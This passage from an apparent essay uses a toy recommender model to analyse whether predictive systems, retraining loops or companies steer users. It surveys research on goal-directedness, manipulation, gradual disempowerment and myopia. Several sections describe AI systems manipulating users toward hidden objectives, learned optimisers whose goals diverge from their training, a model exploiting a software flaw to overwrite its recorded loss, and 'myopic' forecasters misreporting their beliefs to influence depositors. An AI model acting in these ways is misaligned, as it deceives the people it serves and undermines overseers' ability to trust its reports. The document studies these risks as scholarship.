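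A control incentive shows only that influence would help. Everitt and colleagues have a separate concept, the response incentive, for variables that every optimal policy responds to. In their example of a university that predicts applicants' grades, an optimal predictor uses the applicant's school because it affects the grade, and ignores gender because it carries no information. If we let the choice of θ depend on ε, every policy that minimises loss after deployment must respond to ε, because the best value of θ is μ/(1 − 2ε). Plain retraining also responds to ε, but it arrives at μ/(1 − ε) instead.

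These two formulas separate two causes of the rise in θ. Retraining raises θ from 0.10 to 0.143 because the model is fitted to records that have changed. Selection on separate audiences raises it further, to 0.25, because a higher θ makes viewers easier to predict. Both increases disappear when ε is zero, so an experimenter who only switched off the influence would see θ fall in either case and could not tell the two explanations apart.

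A better experiment keeps the records the same and changes the source of the pattern in them. The table compares three platforms where, under a model with θ = 0.143, viewers finish 64.3 per cent of clips with X = +1. The predictions weaken the pattern on one platform, have no effect on it on another, and strengthen it on the third.

| μ | ε | Where plain retraining settles | Where selection on separate audiences settles |
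|---|---|---|---|
| 0.186 | −0.3 | 0.143 | 0.116 |
| 0.143 | 0 | 0.143 | 0.143 |
| 0.100 | 0.3 | 0.143 | 0.250 |

Plain retraining ends at the same value each time because it treats patterns created by its own predictions like any others. Selection ends at three different values, depending on whether influence on viewers would help or hurt accuracy. This is strong evidence that selection exploits the influence and plain retraining does not. The records alone could not provide this evidence, because those made under θ = 0.143 look the same on all three platforms.

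The comparison is also relevant to a disagreement about how to remove control incentives. Everitt and colleagues suggested scoring a recommender on clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that changing those opinions would not improve the score. Kenton and colleagues reply that whether this works depends on where the user model comes from. Developers commonly fit such models to past clicks. If people then reacted differently to recommended posts, the user model would change, which would change the recommendations. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as goal-directed influence on people.

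By that standard, plain retraining would also influence viewers in a goal-directed way, because viewers' reactions change the records and the records change θ. But the recommender uses its user model to choose the posts that should get the most clicks, whereas plain retraining only copies the pattern it finds. The table shows that a causal chain from people's reactions to the policy is not sufficient for goal-directed influence, though it may be necessary.

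The display rule can supply a goal that the predictor lacks. Kenton and colleagues describe a common reinforcement learning design with two parts, a critic that predicts the reward of each action and an actor that takes the action with the highest predicted reward. The critic minimises the squared error of its predictions. Kenton and colleagues say it would be a mistake to treat the critic as the only agent, because the diagram would then show no incentive to influence the reward, although the two parts together do have one.

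A watch-time predictor resembles the critic, and a rule that shows viewers the clip with the longest predicted watch time resembles the actor. Together they select clips for watch time, although the predictor's loss rewards only accuracy. The coin leaves out this choice among clips and represents the display rule by the fixed number ε. Its results therefore apply to retraining and do not rule out a goal that comes from the display rule and exists before any retraining.

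### A marble in a bowl

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, proposes a test that doesn't require a score. An optimising system tends to move towards a small set of target states from a much larger set of starting states, and still does so if disturbed along the way. For example, a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent will reach the same answer even if someone overwrites its current estimate while it is running. A group of builders also passes the test, since they will replace a wall that someone removes overnight.

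A satellite fails because a small push puts it into a new orbit and nothing brings it back. A frozen coin model also fails, because an overwritten parameter keeps its new value. Plain retraining passes because it returns to 0.143 even from 0.25. Selection on separate audiences also passes, but it moves in the opposite direction, from 0.143 back to about 0.25.

Some retraining loops do not pass. The watch-time predictions have no target state when feedback is too strong, because they grow without limit. In the example of police patrols in two areas with equal crime rates, the final split depends on chance discoveries early on. Flint excludes billiard balls for a similar reason, since moving one ball changes where they all come to rest.

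A marble that rolls to the bottom of a bowl passes this test too, as does a cooling cup of coffee. Flint accepts this. He treats optimisation as a matter of degree and counts a ball in a valley as a weak optimising system. A barrier on the slope will stop the ball, but a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom will lift it over. The system with the robot is more robust because it reaches the same state despite more kinds of disturbance.

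We can test the loops' robustness by halving the prominence the platform gives to high predictions, which lowers ε from 0.3 to 0.15. Under plain retraining, the chance that viewers finish a clip with X = +1 falls from 0.643 to 0.618. Under selection, it falls from 0.675 to 0.621. A system that was trying to keep the chance at 0.675 would compensate by raising θ to 0.5. Selection instead lowers θ from 0.25 to 0.143, because exaggerating now gains less. With respect to viewers' behaviour, both loops are more like the ball than the robot. Selection reliably returns to the lowest loss it can reach, regardless of how that changes viewers' behaviour.

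Flint also measures how easily a tiny change can give a system a new target while leaving it just as effective. Changing a few memory cells can make a robot move a vase somewhere else, but no tiny change will make a ball roll to a different place in the valley. The coin platform's two loops would respond differently if an engineer changed one line of code to replace squared error with the share of clips with X = +1 that viewers finish. Selection on separate audiences would start to raise θ, and would continue to 0.5, the highest value that keeps predictions between 0 and 1. In the inner step, all values of θ would tie, because viewers have already finished or abandoned every clip in the records.

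An outer loop can therefore select for any result the platform can measure after deployment, including results that no loss on fixed records could express. The convergence test alone does not reveal this difference. Its basic form is too easy to pass, although Flint's further measures of robustness and retargeting make it more informative.

### Predicting behaviour from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn this into a comparison between two descriptions. They describe a device by how it turns inputs into outputs, and an agent by the function it optimises. They then apply Bayes' rule to a system's behaviour to calculate the probability that it is an agent rather than a device.

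Kenton and colleagues raise two problems for this approach. When a system has only a few possible behaviours, a description in terms of a goal cannot be much shorter than a list of what it does. The coin model has this problem, since 1/2 + θX is already a very short description. The approach also relies only on what a system actually does, so the rock in the pipe may count as an agent.

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) replaces the choice between agent and device with a score. The calculation starts with a candidate goal, expressed as a utility function, and finds the most random behaviour that achieves each possible level of success. This produces a range of hypothetical agents that share the goal but differ in how well they achieve it. The score is how much better the best-fitting agent predicts the system's behaviour than chance does, measured in natural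 logarithms.

When there is a single decision, the imaginary agents choose each option with a probability proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β represents competence. If a mouse heads towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best-fitting agent does too, and the average logarithm of the probability the agent assigns to the mouse's moves is −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always heads for the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the score measures how unlikely the result is to be an accident, whatever its direction.

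MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. When ε is zero, the coin cannot affect viewers' behaviour, so every version of it scores zero for goals about that behaviour. The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In a test by MacDermott and colleagues, an agent in a small grid world had to reach a goal region while avoiding a cliff. When they widened the region from one square to three, the best policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8, because more policies now did well and success was therefore weaker evidence of a goal.

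To apply the measure to the coin, suppose that the platform must choose θ from the 51 values 0, 0.01, 0.02, ..., 0.50. The maximum score is then ln 51, or 3.93. If the candidate goal is a low loss after deployment, selection on separate audiences scores 3.93, because it ends at θ = 0.25, the best of the 51 values. Plain retraining ends closest to θ = 0.14, which an agent with any real skill at lowering the loss would rarely choose, and its score is also only 0.14. But if the candidate goal is to fit the records already collected, plain retraining scores 3.93. By this measure too, plain retraining has a goal of a kind, which is to match its data.

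But a model with θ set to 0.25 by a typing mistake would also score 3.93 for low loss after deployment. This is the problem of the rock again, and the remedy is to observe the system under different conditions. Suppose ε takes the values −0.3, 0 and 0.3 equally often. The mistyped model has θ = 0.25 every time, and its score drops to 0.08. Selection chooses the best available value in each case and still scores 3.93. Plain retraining scores 1.0, because it also lowers θ when ε is lower, but by the wrong amount. MacDermott and colleagues mention that such changes might separate true goals from spurious ones, but leave this to future work.

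The measure is also very sensitive to the choice of variables, as its inventors warn. Any system that never acts at random gets the maximum score when the measure is applied to its own actions, because we can always define a goal of taking exactly those actions. Leaving out the variable that matters causes the opposite error. Suppose we test only for goals about how often viewers finish clips with X = +1. The share of these clips finished rises linearly with θ, so the only possible goals are to raise it or to lower it, and they favour opposite ends of the range. Selection's value of 0.25 lies exactly halfway between those ends, so neither goal predicts it better than chance, and selection scores zero. Plain retraining scores 0.30, as if it were weakly trying to make viewers finish fewer of these clips.

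An auditor who relied on that calculation would suspect the wrong loop. Selection changes viewers more, but those changes serve to make them predictable, which an audit can detect only if it includes the loss. MacDermott and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a lack of evidence for a goal, not as evidence that there is none. Their method also requires running different policies in the system's real or simulated environment, so historical records would not be enough.

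### The verdicts compared

The table gives the results for the coin. In it, "selection" means selection on separate audiences. If the platform instead scores every model on pooled records, the outer loop settles at the same point as plain retraining.

| Test | Frozen model | Plain retraining | Selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does θ change if predictions affect viewers differently? | No | Yes | Yes |
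| With the same records, does θ depend on whether influence would pay? | No | No | Yes |
| Does θ return to its old value after a disturbance? | No | Yes, to 0.143 | Yes, to about 0.25 |
| How well does the goal of low loss after deployment predict θ? (maximum 3.93) | 3.93 if θ happens to be 0.25 | 0.14 | 3.93 |
| How well does it do so across three display rules? | 0.08 for θ = 0.25 | 1.0 | 3.93 |

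Plain retraining gets the most mixed results across the tests. The tests it passes show that it adapts and converges, which it could do with no goal beyond matching the data. To count as steering, a loop must change viewers because of the effect that change has on a score. The comparison of platforms with identical records tests this most directly, and plain retraining fails it, although the model still changes how viewers behave.

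Whether the frozen model fails these tests depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a blueprint for a thermometer. If the analyst's diagram includes the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings, the blueprint is the decision. Without the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision, because a different temperature scale would have led to a different thermometer. Similarly, an analyst who knew only which model each platform had deployed and what loss resulted might classify those models as decisions. Adding the monthly comparisons to the diagram would move the decision to the outer loop.

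Even for selection, the result is a matter of degree, because real audiences are never fully separate. The more the groups influence one another, the closer selection settles to the stable point, and the more viewings an auditor needs to distinguish it from plain retraining. A loop could therefore exploit its influence slightly for years and still pass an audit with too few viewers.

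## Does the steering belong to the model, the loop or the organisation?

Suppose a platform has selected coin models on separate audiences until θ reached 0.25, at which point viewers finish 67.5 per cent of clips with X = +1. If predictions had no influence, they would finish 60 per cent. To find out where the extra 7.5 points come from, an investigator could freeze the model, put a different kind of model into the same loop, or keep the model and change who replaces models and what score they use.

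### Three interventions

The model only maintains the level that the loop has reached. If the platform freezes the model at θ = 0.25, the figure stays at 67.5 per cent, which on its own seems to suggest that the model does the steering. But if the platform had frozen the model six months into the process, at θ = 0.203, the figure would have stayed at 66.1 per cent. Real viewers' habits may go on changing under a frozen model, so with them the figure may not stay fixed.

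To test whether the architecture matters, the investigator could replace the formula 1/2 + θX with a table that stores one prediction for each kind of clip. Fitted to the existing records, the table predicts 0.675 for X = +1, without the exaggeration. If the same monthly comparisons move each entry in steps of 0.01, the prediction returns to about 0.75 after seven months, so the loop rebuilds the exaggeration in a model that never contained it. If the model instead gives every clip the same prediction, and the two kinds of clip are equally common, the loop leaves that prediction at 1/2 and the share of clips finished falls back to 60 per cent. This would show that the shift needs a model that can tell the two kinds of clip apart, but not that the old model had an aim.

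The third intervention changes two things, which the investigator should vary one at a time. If a new team takes over the comparisons but keeps the same score and separate audiences, θ stays near 0.25. As before, pooling the records would lower θ to 0.143, and scoring models by the share of clips with X = +1 that viewers finish would raise it to 0.5. In this example, θ depends on the score and the arrangement of audiences rather than on which team runs the comparisons.

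In the closest published experiment, Krueger and colleagues kept the learner and its loss and added an outer loop, but they did this in simulation. Outsiders can rarely intervene on a real platform. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) note in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* that almost all popular platforms keep their recommenders proprietary, and that a company has little reason to permit research that might embarrass it.

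The interventions can give different answers because the causes multiply. When a share s of the feedback on each audience comes from its own model, selection raises θ above the stable point by

μsε / ((1 − ε)(1 − (1 + s)ε)).

The numerator combines a pattern in viewers' tastes that the model must be able to pick up (μ), the separation of audiences in the loop's comparisons (s), and the weight that the company's display rule gives to predictions (ε). If any of these is zero, the excess disappears, so an investigator who changes only one of them may mistake it for the sole source. The excess can't be divided into percentage shares for each factor, just as a rectangle's area can't be divided between its width and its height.

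A better approach is to compare what rival explanations predict for all three interventions.

| Intervention | The model plans its influence | The loop selects for influence | Managers choose models for their influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the model, then change the display rule | Predictions may adapt | Predictions stay the same | Predictions stay the same |
| Put a new architecture in the same loop | The shift disappears unless training produces it again | The shift returns | The shift returns if the managers keep choosing |
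| Keep the model but change the score or the managers | The shift may persist | The shift follows the score | The shift follows the managers |

### A model that uses its own influence

The coin model has one number and no information about how viewers react to it, so it cannot plan, though a larger model might. A commenter on *Optimisation* suggests that when the environment is complicated and varies from place to place, selection tends to produce systems that make predictions. The easiest solution may then be a system that works out local responses for itself, as mammals do. Another commenter identifies this as the main idea of "Risks from Learned Optimisation", the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, and adds that the resulting system may have a different objective from the process that selected it.

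In a recommender, the loop would reward accuracy, and the model would learn how its recommendations change viewers and use that knowledge to make viewers more predictable. It might adjust even with frozen parameters, if its inputs showed that viewers had begun to react differently. We could attribute the steering to the model even though the loop produced it, just as we attribute people's plans to them even though evolution produced their brains.

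Carroll and colleagues would say a model has reached this stage, and has intent, if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They also cite a stricter definition by their co-author Ashton, which draws on criminal law. A system intends a result if it has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause the result, and benefits from it. The outer loop in the coin example has alternatives and obtains a lower loss, but it neither observes nor foresees the change in viewers. An engineer who had worked through the loss formula could meet all four conditions.

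There is some evidence that training can produce representations nobody designed. Carroll and colleagues cite agents trained to play capture-the-flag whose neural activity tracked the status of the flag, and language models that seemed to represent the state of a board after training only on game transcripts. But a model that represents a viewer's mood might not represent its own effect on that mood, or might not use that information even if it does.

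*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which agents pursuing hidden incentives measurably changed users' beliefs during everyday advice conversations. It adapts the structure of their manipulative model to test whether a disclosure interface can counter the effect. Because the researchers build the manipulation into such a model, this work is evidence of what a hidden objective can do, but not of whether repeated retraining would create one.

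Looking inside the model may not settle the matter either. Carroll and colleagues warn that an AI system may divide up the world differently from people, with no clear boundary between a person's beliefs, their preferences and the system itself. Its planning might then not look like planning to change anyone's mind, even if it did so. So failing to find a representation of influence would be weak evidence that the model has none.

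### Ends and means

Krueger and colleagues look beyond the model for a different reason. They argue that a performance metric specifies the ends designers want, while the choice of learning algorithm helps specify the means. A model can score well on accuracy either by understanding readers or by making them easier to predict, and the choice of algorithm may affect which it does.

The coin example fits this argument, since pooled records and separate audiences lead to different models under the same squared error. An engineer who chooses between these arrangements is partly choosing how to treat viewers, though the choice looks like a detail of experimental design. Krueger and colleagues note that developers commonly hide such incentives by training offline, on data collected earlier. They consider this brittle if the developers don't know what is hiding the incentive, because an apparently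 harmless change to the algorithm could reveal it.

A passage in *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* also supports this position. It observes that outer optimisation processes evaluate what actually happened along particular paths and do not model the expected consequences of many possible futures. If steering requires that a shift occur because of what it achieves, the loop's comparison of results is the part of the system that meets this requirement.

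It is hard to decide what the loop includes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that training, retraining and tuning a recommender on short-term metrics might favour long-term manipulative strategies that increase company profits. People may carry out much of this outer loop. An engineer tries a new setting, sees that viewers leave, and restores the old one. A manager cancels a project because its results are disappointing. These decisions select models as population-based training does, but the selection rule isn't written in any program. The more the comparison depends on people's judgement, the harder it is to distinguish the claim that the loop steers from the claim that the company does.

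### The company as an agent

A company chooses the score, the data, the display rule and when to replace one model with another. Fybish and Susnjak say that firms with high performative power can use predictive models to steer populations towards more profitable outcomes. On this view, the loop and the model are both instruments. Similarly, a comment on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* says that corrigible systems, which accept correction from the people in charge, act like components of a larger agent rather than agents in their own right. There is therefore more reason to look for the aim in whatever a model obeys when the model is more obedient.

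But a company is made of parts, so this position needs to explain how a group can have aims. Philosophers who defend group agency often begin with a problem in majority voting. Suppose three managers must decide whether to score models on separate audiences. They agree that they should do so only if it would improve accuracy and its effects on viewers would be acceptable. One manager accepts both claims, another accepts only the claim about accuracy, and the third accepts only the claim about viewers. Each claim has a majority of two to one, so a company that votes on them separately adopts the arrangement, although two of its three managers think it should not. The decision follows from the company's procedure and from reasons the company has endorsed, so defenders of group agency conclude that we sometimes need to refer to the group's own judgements.

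*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests what such a group needs when it says that humanity as a whole, unlike a coordinated group, has no defined locus of authority, no explicit objectives and no deliberately designed control loop. A platform company has all three for accuracy and revenue, but it may have none for the effect of its predictions on viewers. In that case, the company deliberately steers its error rate but does not control how its predictions change viewers.

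The way companies divide their work makes it likely that no one sees the whole feedback loop. Fybish and Susnjak describe Pagan and colleagues' classification, in which feedback may alter the mix of people in the data, the people themselves, the recorded features, the records available for training, or the outcomes. Different teams often control these parts. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* quotes a business article that advises companies to separate the statisticians and software developers from the managers who use their results. The article's example is an industrial company whose analysts forecast staffing needs and gave managers a simple display of the necessary actions. There, the analysts may not know how their forecasts affect staffing, and the managers may not know that the next forecast will treat the result as independent evidence.

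A defender of group agency could reply that the company knows what its teams know between them. But if one team knows that exaggeration lowers the loss and another knows how strongly predictions affect the screen, the company still hasn't drawn the conclusion that follows from both facts. The change in viewers would count as one of the company's aims only if the company at some point put these facts together and acted on them. The case for calling the company responsible doesn't depend on finding such an aim.

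### Results that nobody aims at

An invisible-hand explanation explains an orderly result through the actions of people who were each pursuing something else. The phrase comes from Adam Smith, and markets are the usual example. In the coin example, one engineer wants clean experiments, another wants accurate predictions and a designer wants viewers to find clips they like. Together they make viewers easier to predict, and it would be a mistake to look for a planner, because nobody planned this result. Douglas thinks political extremists often make this mistake when they correctly notice that a system works against them but overestimate how much of it anybody designed.

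In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extend this kind of explanation to whole societies. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve human interests fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems need human labour and thought. A state that depends on its citizens' taxes has a reason to educate them, and a harmful ideology loses its carriers if it destroys the community that holds it. If AI systems replace people in these roles, these constraints weaken. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that do not, and states face similar pressure from rival states. This drift does not require a deliberate scheme or a grab for power by AI systems, and it could occur even if every AI system did what its local operator specified.

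One of Kulveit and colleagues' examples is a retraining loop. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes adopted an emotionally volatile character that called itself Sydney. Users posted the conversations, journalists wrote about them, and the character entered the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that models from other companies, including Llama 3.1 405B, behave similarly after a few lines of prompting. They interpret Sydney as an early case of a cultural pattern that spreads partly because machines reproduce it easily. The harm was small, and one case cannot show how strong such selection is.

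The usual safeguards may also fail together. If the state redistributes the profits of AI to people who have lost their jobs, those people come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden from one system to another, and use it to answer the objection that people would notice the problem and use one institution to correct the others.

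In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) replies that their scenario contains only feedback that reinforces the risk. He thinks it treats technology as the main actor and leaves out organised resistance, conflict and changes in how people interpret events. Invisible-hand explanations are vulnerable to this criticism because people who learn of a pattern can act against it. A widely believed warning about disempowerment might even prevent what it predicts. The Sydney case gives Jedlička some support, since companies now usually modify their public models to prevent that behaviour. But Sydney embarrassed the companies, so they had a commercial reason to act. Cases are harder when the people best placed to intervene profit from the trend. Douglas says that the objection "nobody wants this so it won't happen" has some force, but not much.

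Other critics doubt that the result would be ownerless. A commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* finds the dynamics plausible but expects them to concentrate power among some humans, or among AI systems that are misaligned in the ordinary sense, instead of disempowering everyone. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* guesses that the gradual scenarios are ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment. It adds that handing decisions to well-aligned AI could be an improvement, given how selfish and incompetent people can be. The interviewer Rob Wiblin asks in what sense humans would have lost economic power if they own all the AI systems and receive the profits. The reply is that competition can still produce a race to the bottom, even if each person's AI is perfectly loyal.

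If the critics are right about concentration, identifiable people would benefit from the drift and could change it, so "nobody owns it" is a poor description even if nobody planned it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes delegation from permanent disempowerment. People routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the objectives, the rules and who has authority. They are permanently disempowered only if they also lose those means and have no realistic way to restore them. The coin platform is far from that point. Although nobody planned the change in its viewers, its managers could stop it by altering the display rule, which they can do whenever they like.

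### Manipulation without intent

Calling an unplanned shift in viewers "manipulation" can make several claims at once. Carroll and colleagues separate four: that the system has an incentive to influence people, that it intends to, that the influence is covert, and that it causes harm. Their example is a recommender that maximises engagement by drawing users into a long video series, which they keep watching because they have already spent hours on it rather than because they are interested. This could be the best strategy for raising the engagement score whether or not anything in the system plans it.

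In the coin example with separate audiences, there is an incentive because more predictable viewers lower the loss. Neither the frozen model nor the loop has intent in the sense of planning. The influence is probably covert, since viewers are unlikely to know that the comparison rewards exaggeration. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* defines manipulation as covert steering towards an objective hidden from the user. This definition fits an assistant with secret instructions, but it fits the coin example less well because the company may not know about the effect on viewers either.

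Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a single definition of manipulation, and they explain the problems with simpler ones. If manipulation requires intent, we need an agreed way to measure intent, and there isn't one. If it requires only covert, harmful behaviour that the training rewards, it includes a system that does something harmful once while trying actions at random. Selection falls between these cases, because the coin model's exaggeration is systematic even though no one intended it.

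Whether the steering harms viewers is a separate question. Carroll and colleagues cite one definition under which an action harms a person if she would have been better off overall without it. For a recommender, "without it" could mean, for example, random recommendations, a list in order of date, a competitor's system or no platform at all. The selected model raises completion of clips with X = +1 by 7.5 percentage points compared with a platform that ignores its predictions, and by 3.2 points compared with plain retraining. Neither figure measures whether viewers are worse off. A change in users doesn't establish harm either, since a system that chooses maths exercises is useful only if it changes its users.

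One proposal is to ask people how much time they would like to spend on a platform next month, and later whether they approve of how they have changed. Carroll and colleagues find this promising because it relies on what users say they want. Judgement would still be needed, since a platform's interests may conflict with the answers and a person may approve of a change only because the change itself led them to approve.

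Evidence from real platforms is suggestive but mixed. Carroll and colleagues report that recommender companies have had to push angry content and clickbait down their rankings. This could be because the systems had learned that such posts attract engagement, or because publishers had learned it and supplied more of them, so we cannot tell from the need for down-ranking whether the model, the loop or the market was responsible.

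### Answering for an unintended shift

Saying that a loop steers might seem to excuse the people who run it. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* describes how easily people can excuse themselves even without talk of agents. When asked to justify an outcome, the people who predicted it can say they were only trying to predict it, and the people who used the prediction can say they were only responding to what they expected. Both may be sincere, but they share what the article calls a process mistake, which is treating something as independent of their activity when their activity affects it. If they can also blame "the loop", they shift responsibility to something that can't explain itself, apologise or pay compensation.

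Causal explanation is different from moral responsibility, so a loop can be the mechanism that selects for influence while the people who built it are responsible for the result. Carroll and colleagues insist on this when they introduce their notion of intent, writing that they are "emphatically *not* absolving designers". They also mention the philosopher Baron's argument that even a human can manipulate without intending to, by intending some aim and being reckless about how to achieve it. A company that pursues accuracy or watch time without asking how its models obtain it fits this description.

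Whatever changed the viewers is still the cause, even if they would have changed anyway. The article on self-fulfilling prophecies compares such cases to a careless bonfire that starts a forest fire shortly before lightning would have started a similar one.

Responsibility of this kind depends on whether people could have foreseen the effect, and the effect of a self-fulfilling prediction is unusually hard to see. The article describes two hypothetical police captains who receive crime forecasts that a software bug has made random. One sends extra patrols to the predicted hotspots, where the officers record more crime. She concludes that the forecasts work, so she gets no warning that her patrols are distorting the records. The other keeps patrol levels the same and only changes which officers cover the hotspots. She sees that the forecasts fail and looks for the fault.

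Plain retraining on the coin puts the platform in the first captain's position, because the model's predictions at the stable point come true. Selection on separate audiences is easier to detect. After about 160 viewings of clips with X = +1, the gap between the exaggerated prediction and the outcomes is two standard errors wide. Engineers can't identify the cause from the gap alone, but it gives them a reason to ask why their most successful model is so badly calibrated. In this example, the operators of the loop that more plausibly counts as steering also have less excuse for not noticing it.

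Operators who use plain retraining could detect the shift by running a control group in which the predictions don't affect what appears on screen. Viewers in that group would finish 60 per cent of clips with X = +1, and about 1,000 viewings in each group would be enough to distinguish this from the 64.3 per cent at the stable point. The article points out that practical urgency often rules out controlled studies. A hospital or a police force may have that excuse, but it is much weaker for a platform that already runs online trials before each release.

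Foreseeing a result is not enough to make people responsible for it if they cannot avoid it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a firm that refuses to delegate decisions to AI may lose its market to one that agrees. Such a firm has less responsibility for the drift of the whole economy than the coin platform has for its own viewers. It can still be responsible for what it can control, including whether it lobbies against rules that would also bind its competitors.

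For people who did not know and could not easily have known, the article on self-fulfilling prophecies recommends focusing on what they can do from now on. It compares them to people with implicit biases, who may not be fully accountable for the bias but can try to become aware of it. Once a company does know, it has to take some position, and leaving everything as it was is also a choice about its viewers. Fybish and Susnjak describe two positions that the philosopher Khosrowi criticises. Khosrowi thinks that treating performativity as potentially beneficial can let values distort a model until it loses credibility, and that trying to counteract performativity can give up real benefits.

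Knowledge also changes what the company is doing. According to the article, if everyone in a group understands that a forecast will bring about its own outcome, and they issue it for that reason, they are acting to produce the outcome rather than predicting it. If the coin platform's managers learned why θ = 0.25 performs so well and kept it for that reason, the company would be steering its viewers by any definition, even though the model, loop and loss had not changed.

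## What does a guarantee of short-sightedness cover?

A company that doesn't want its predictions to steer anyone could try to guarantee that its models are myopic, meaning that they optimise only the immediate score. AI researchers have proposed myopia as a safety property mainly for oracles, which are AI systems that make forecasts or answer questions without pursuing goals of their own. An oracle's forecasts can still change what people do. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) traces concern about this to a 2017 paper by Armstrong and O'Rorke.

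*Open Problems with Myopia* illustrates the appeal of myopia with a system that imitates a person and gives no weight to the future. Such a system would never imitate the person badly today to make tomorrow's imitation easier. For example, it would not hand them a simple plan just because it could then easily imitate them carrying it out. Its designers would not have to list and forbid every such trick in advance, because later benefits would not affect what the system does.

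A single forecast, a training run, or a whole succession of deployed models can be myopic. Proving that a single forecast is myopic may establish very little about the succession.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Much of the early debate took place on the forum LessWrong, where Demski published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* in 2019, a short story about a forecasting system designed to be as accurate as possible. According to Sempere's *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World* (2020), the story raises several problems. The system's forecasts shape events, so stocks rise when it predicts a rise. Accuracy also favours a predictable world, even a horrible one, because predictable outcomes keep errors low. Later, a cluster of connections inside the system begins to think strategically. The learning algorithm keeps the cluster because its useful information outweighs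 the errors it introduces for other purposes.

Sempere also collects real cases, including a paper on election polls. The paper proves that a pollster can always find a forecast that will come true after publication without changing who wins. There may be other forecasts that also come true, but whose publication changes who wins. Someone who checked only whether the forecast matched the result could not tell the two kinds apart.

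### Why training tends to produce short-sighted predictors

In *Partial Agency* (2019), Demski considers whether a neural network would learn to tamper with its own future data. Suppose it could answer one question slightly worse in a way that made the next question much easier. Training on the first question weakens the connections responsible for the worse answer. Training on the next question strengthens the connections that produced the good answer there, not the ones that made the question easy. Sometimes the same connections do both, but other connections can then be strengthened on the easy question without being weakened on the first. Demski compares these other connections to parasites and expects them to crowd out the manipulative pattern. Reinforcement learning is different because it explicitly tracks how well a strategy does over time.

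Demski calls these very rough intuitions and adds that a process that selects neither for nor against some kind of influence can still produce a system that has preferences about it. For example, a model that plans internally might give short-sighted answers throughout training while having longer-term aims.

Wei Dai objects in a comment that a model could also manipulate the current question. It might learn a goal based on the number in the computer's memory that records its loss, and eventually produce an output that exploits a software flaw to overwrite that number. Another commenter would be very surprised by this, because such a goal requires a complex model of the computer and training tends to favour simple goals. The response was that simpler goals would score worse given enough training on varied enough data. Both sides rely on intuitions about what training favours.

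### Myopic and still manipulative

Demski defines myopia more exactly in *Defining Myopia* (2019), by how much weight each reward, present or future, has in a decision. Under absolute myopia, the decision's own reward has a weight of 1 and all other rewards have a weight of 0. Under episodic myopia, the other rewards in the same episode, such as a single game, also count. Demski points out that even absolute myopia allows a predictor to choose strategically among self-fulfilling prophecies, because doing so raises its score on the current forecast, as a myopic system is supposed to do.

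Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. In their formula, forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent each come true. The example becomes symmetrical if we change the middle value to 50 per cent, so that the chance of a run after a forecast of p is

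f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.5)(p − 0.9).

The curve is S-shaped because a change in the forecast affects depositors most when the forecast is near 50 per cent. A forecast p is a fixed point if it comes true, meaning f(p) = p. If the true chance is q, the expected squared error is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². As with the coin, the first term is noise and the second is the penalty for a wrong forecast.

| Forecast | Chance of a run after publication | Expected squared error |
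|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 6.8% | 0.067 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 99.7% | 93.2% | 0.067 |

Forecasts of 10 and 90 per cent are equally accurate, although one bank in ten suffers a run under the first and nine in ten do under the second. The lowest error comes from a forecast of about 0.3 or 99.7 per cent, but neither is the true probability of a run. A forecaster that cared only about its score on this one forecast would pick one of these two. It would be absolutely myopic, yet it would misreport its beliefs to influence depositors, and under squared error it would have no reason to prefer the forecast under which most banks survive.

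Other scoring rules have the same problem. A rule is strictly proper if forecasters who cannot affect the outcome get their best expected score only by reporting what they believe. For every such rule, Oesterheld and colleagues construct a case with a single fixed point in which a different forecast scores better. As with the coin, a misreport can improve the score more by changing the outcome than it worsens the score by being inaccurate. In the bank example, lowering the forecast from 10 to 9 per cent adds a penalty of 0.00002 and removes 0.004 of noise.

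For squared error and two outcomes, the gap between the best-scoring forecast and the truth is at most the slope of f at that forecast multiplied by the forecast's distance from 50 per cent. The coin's best-scoring forecast, 0.75, reaches this limit, with a gap of 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.075. In simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated linear influence, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the true distribution was 0.1.

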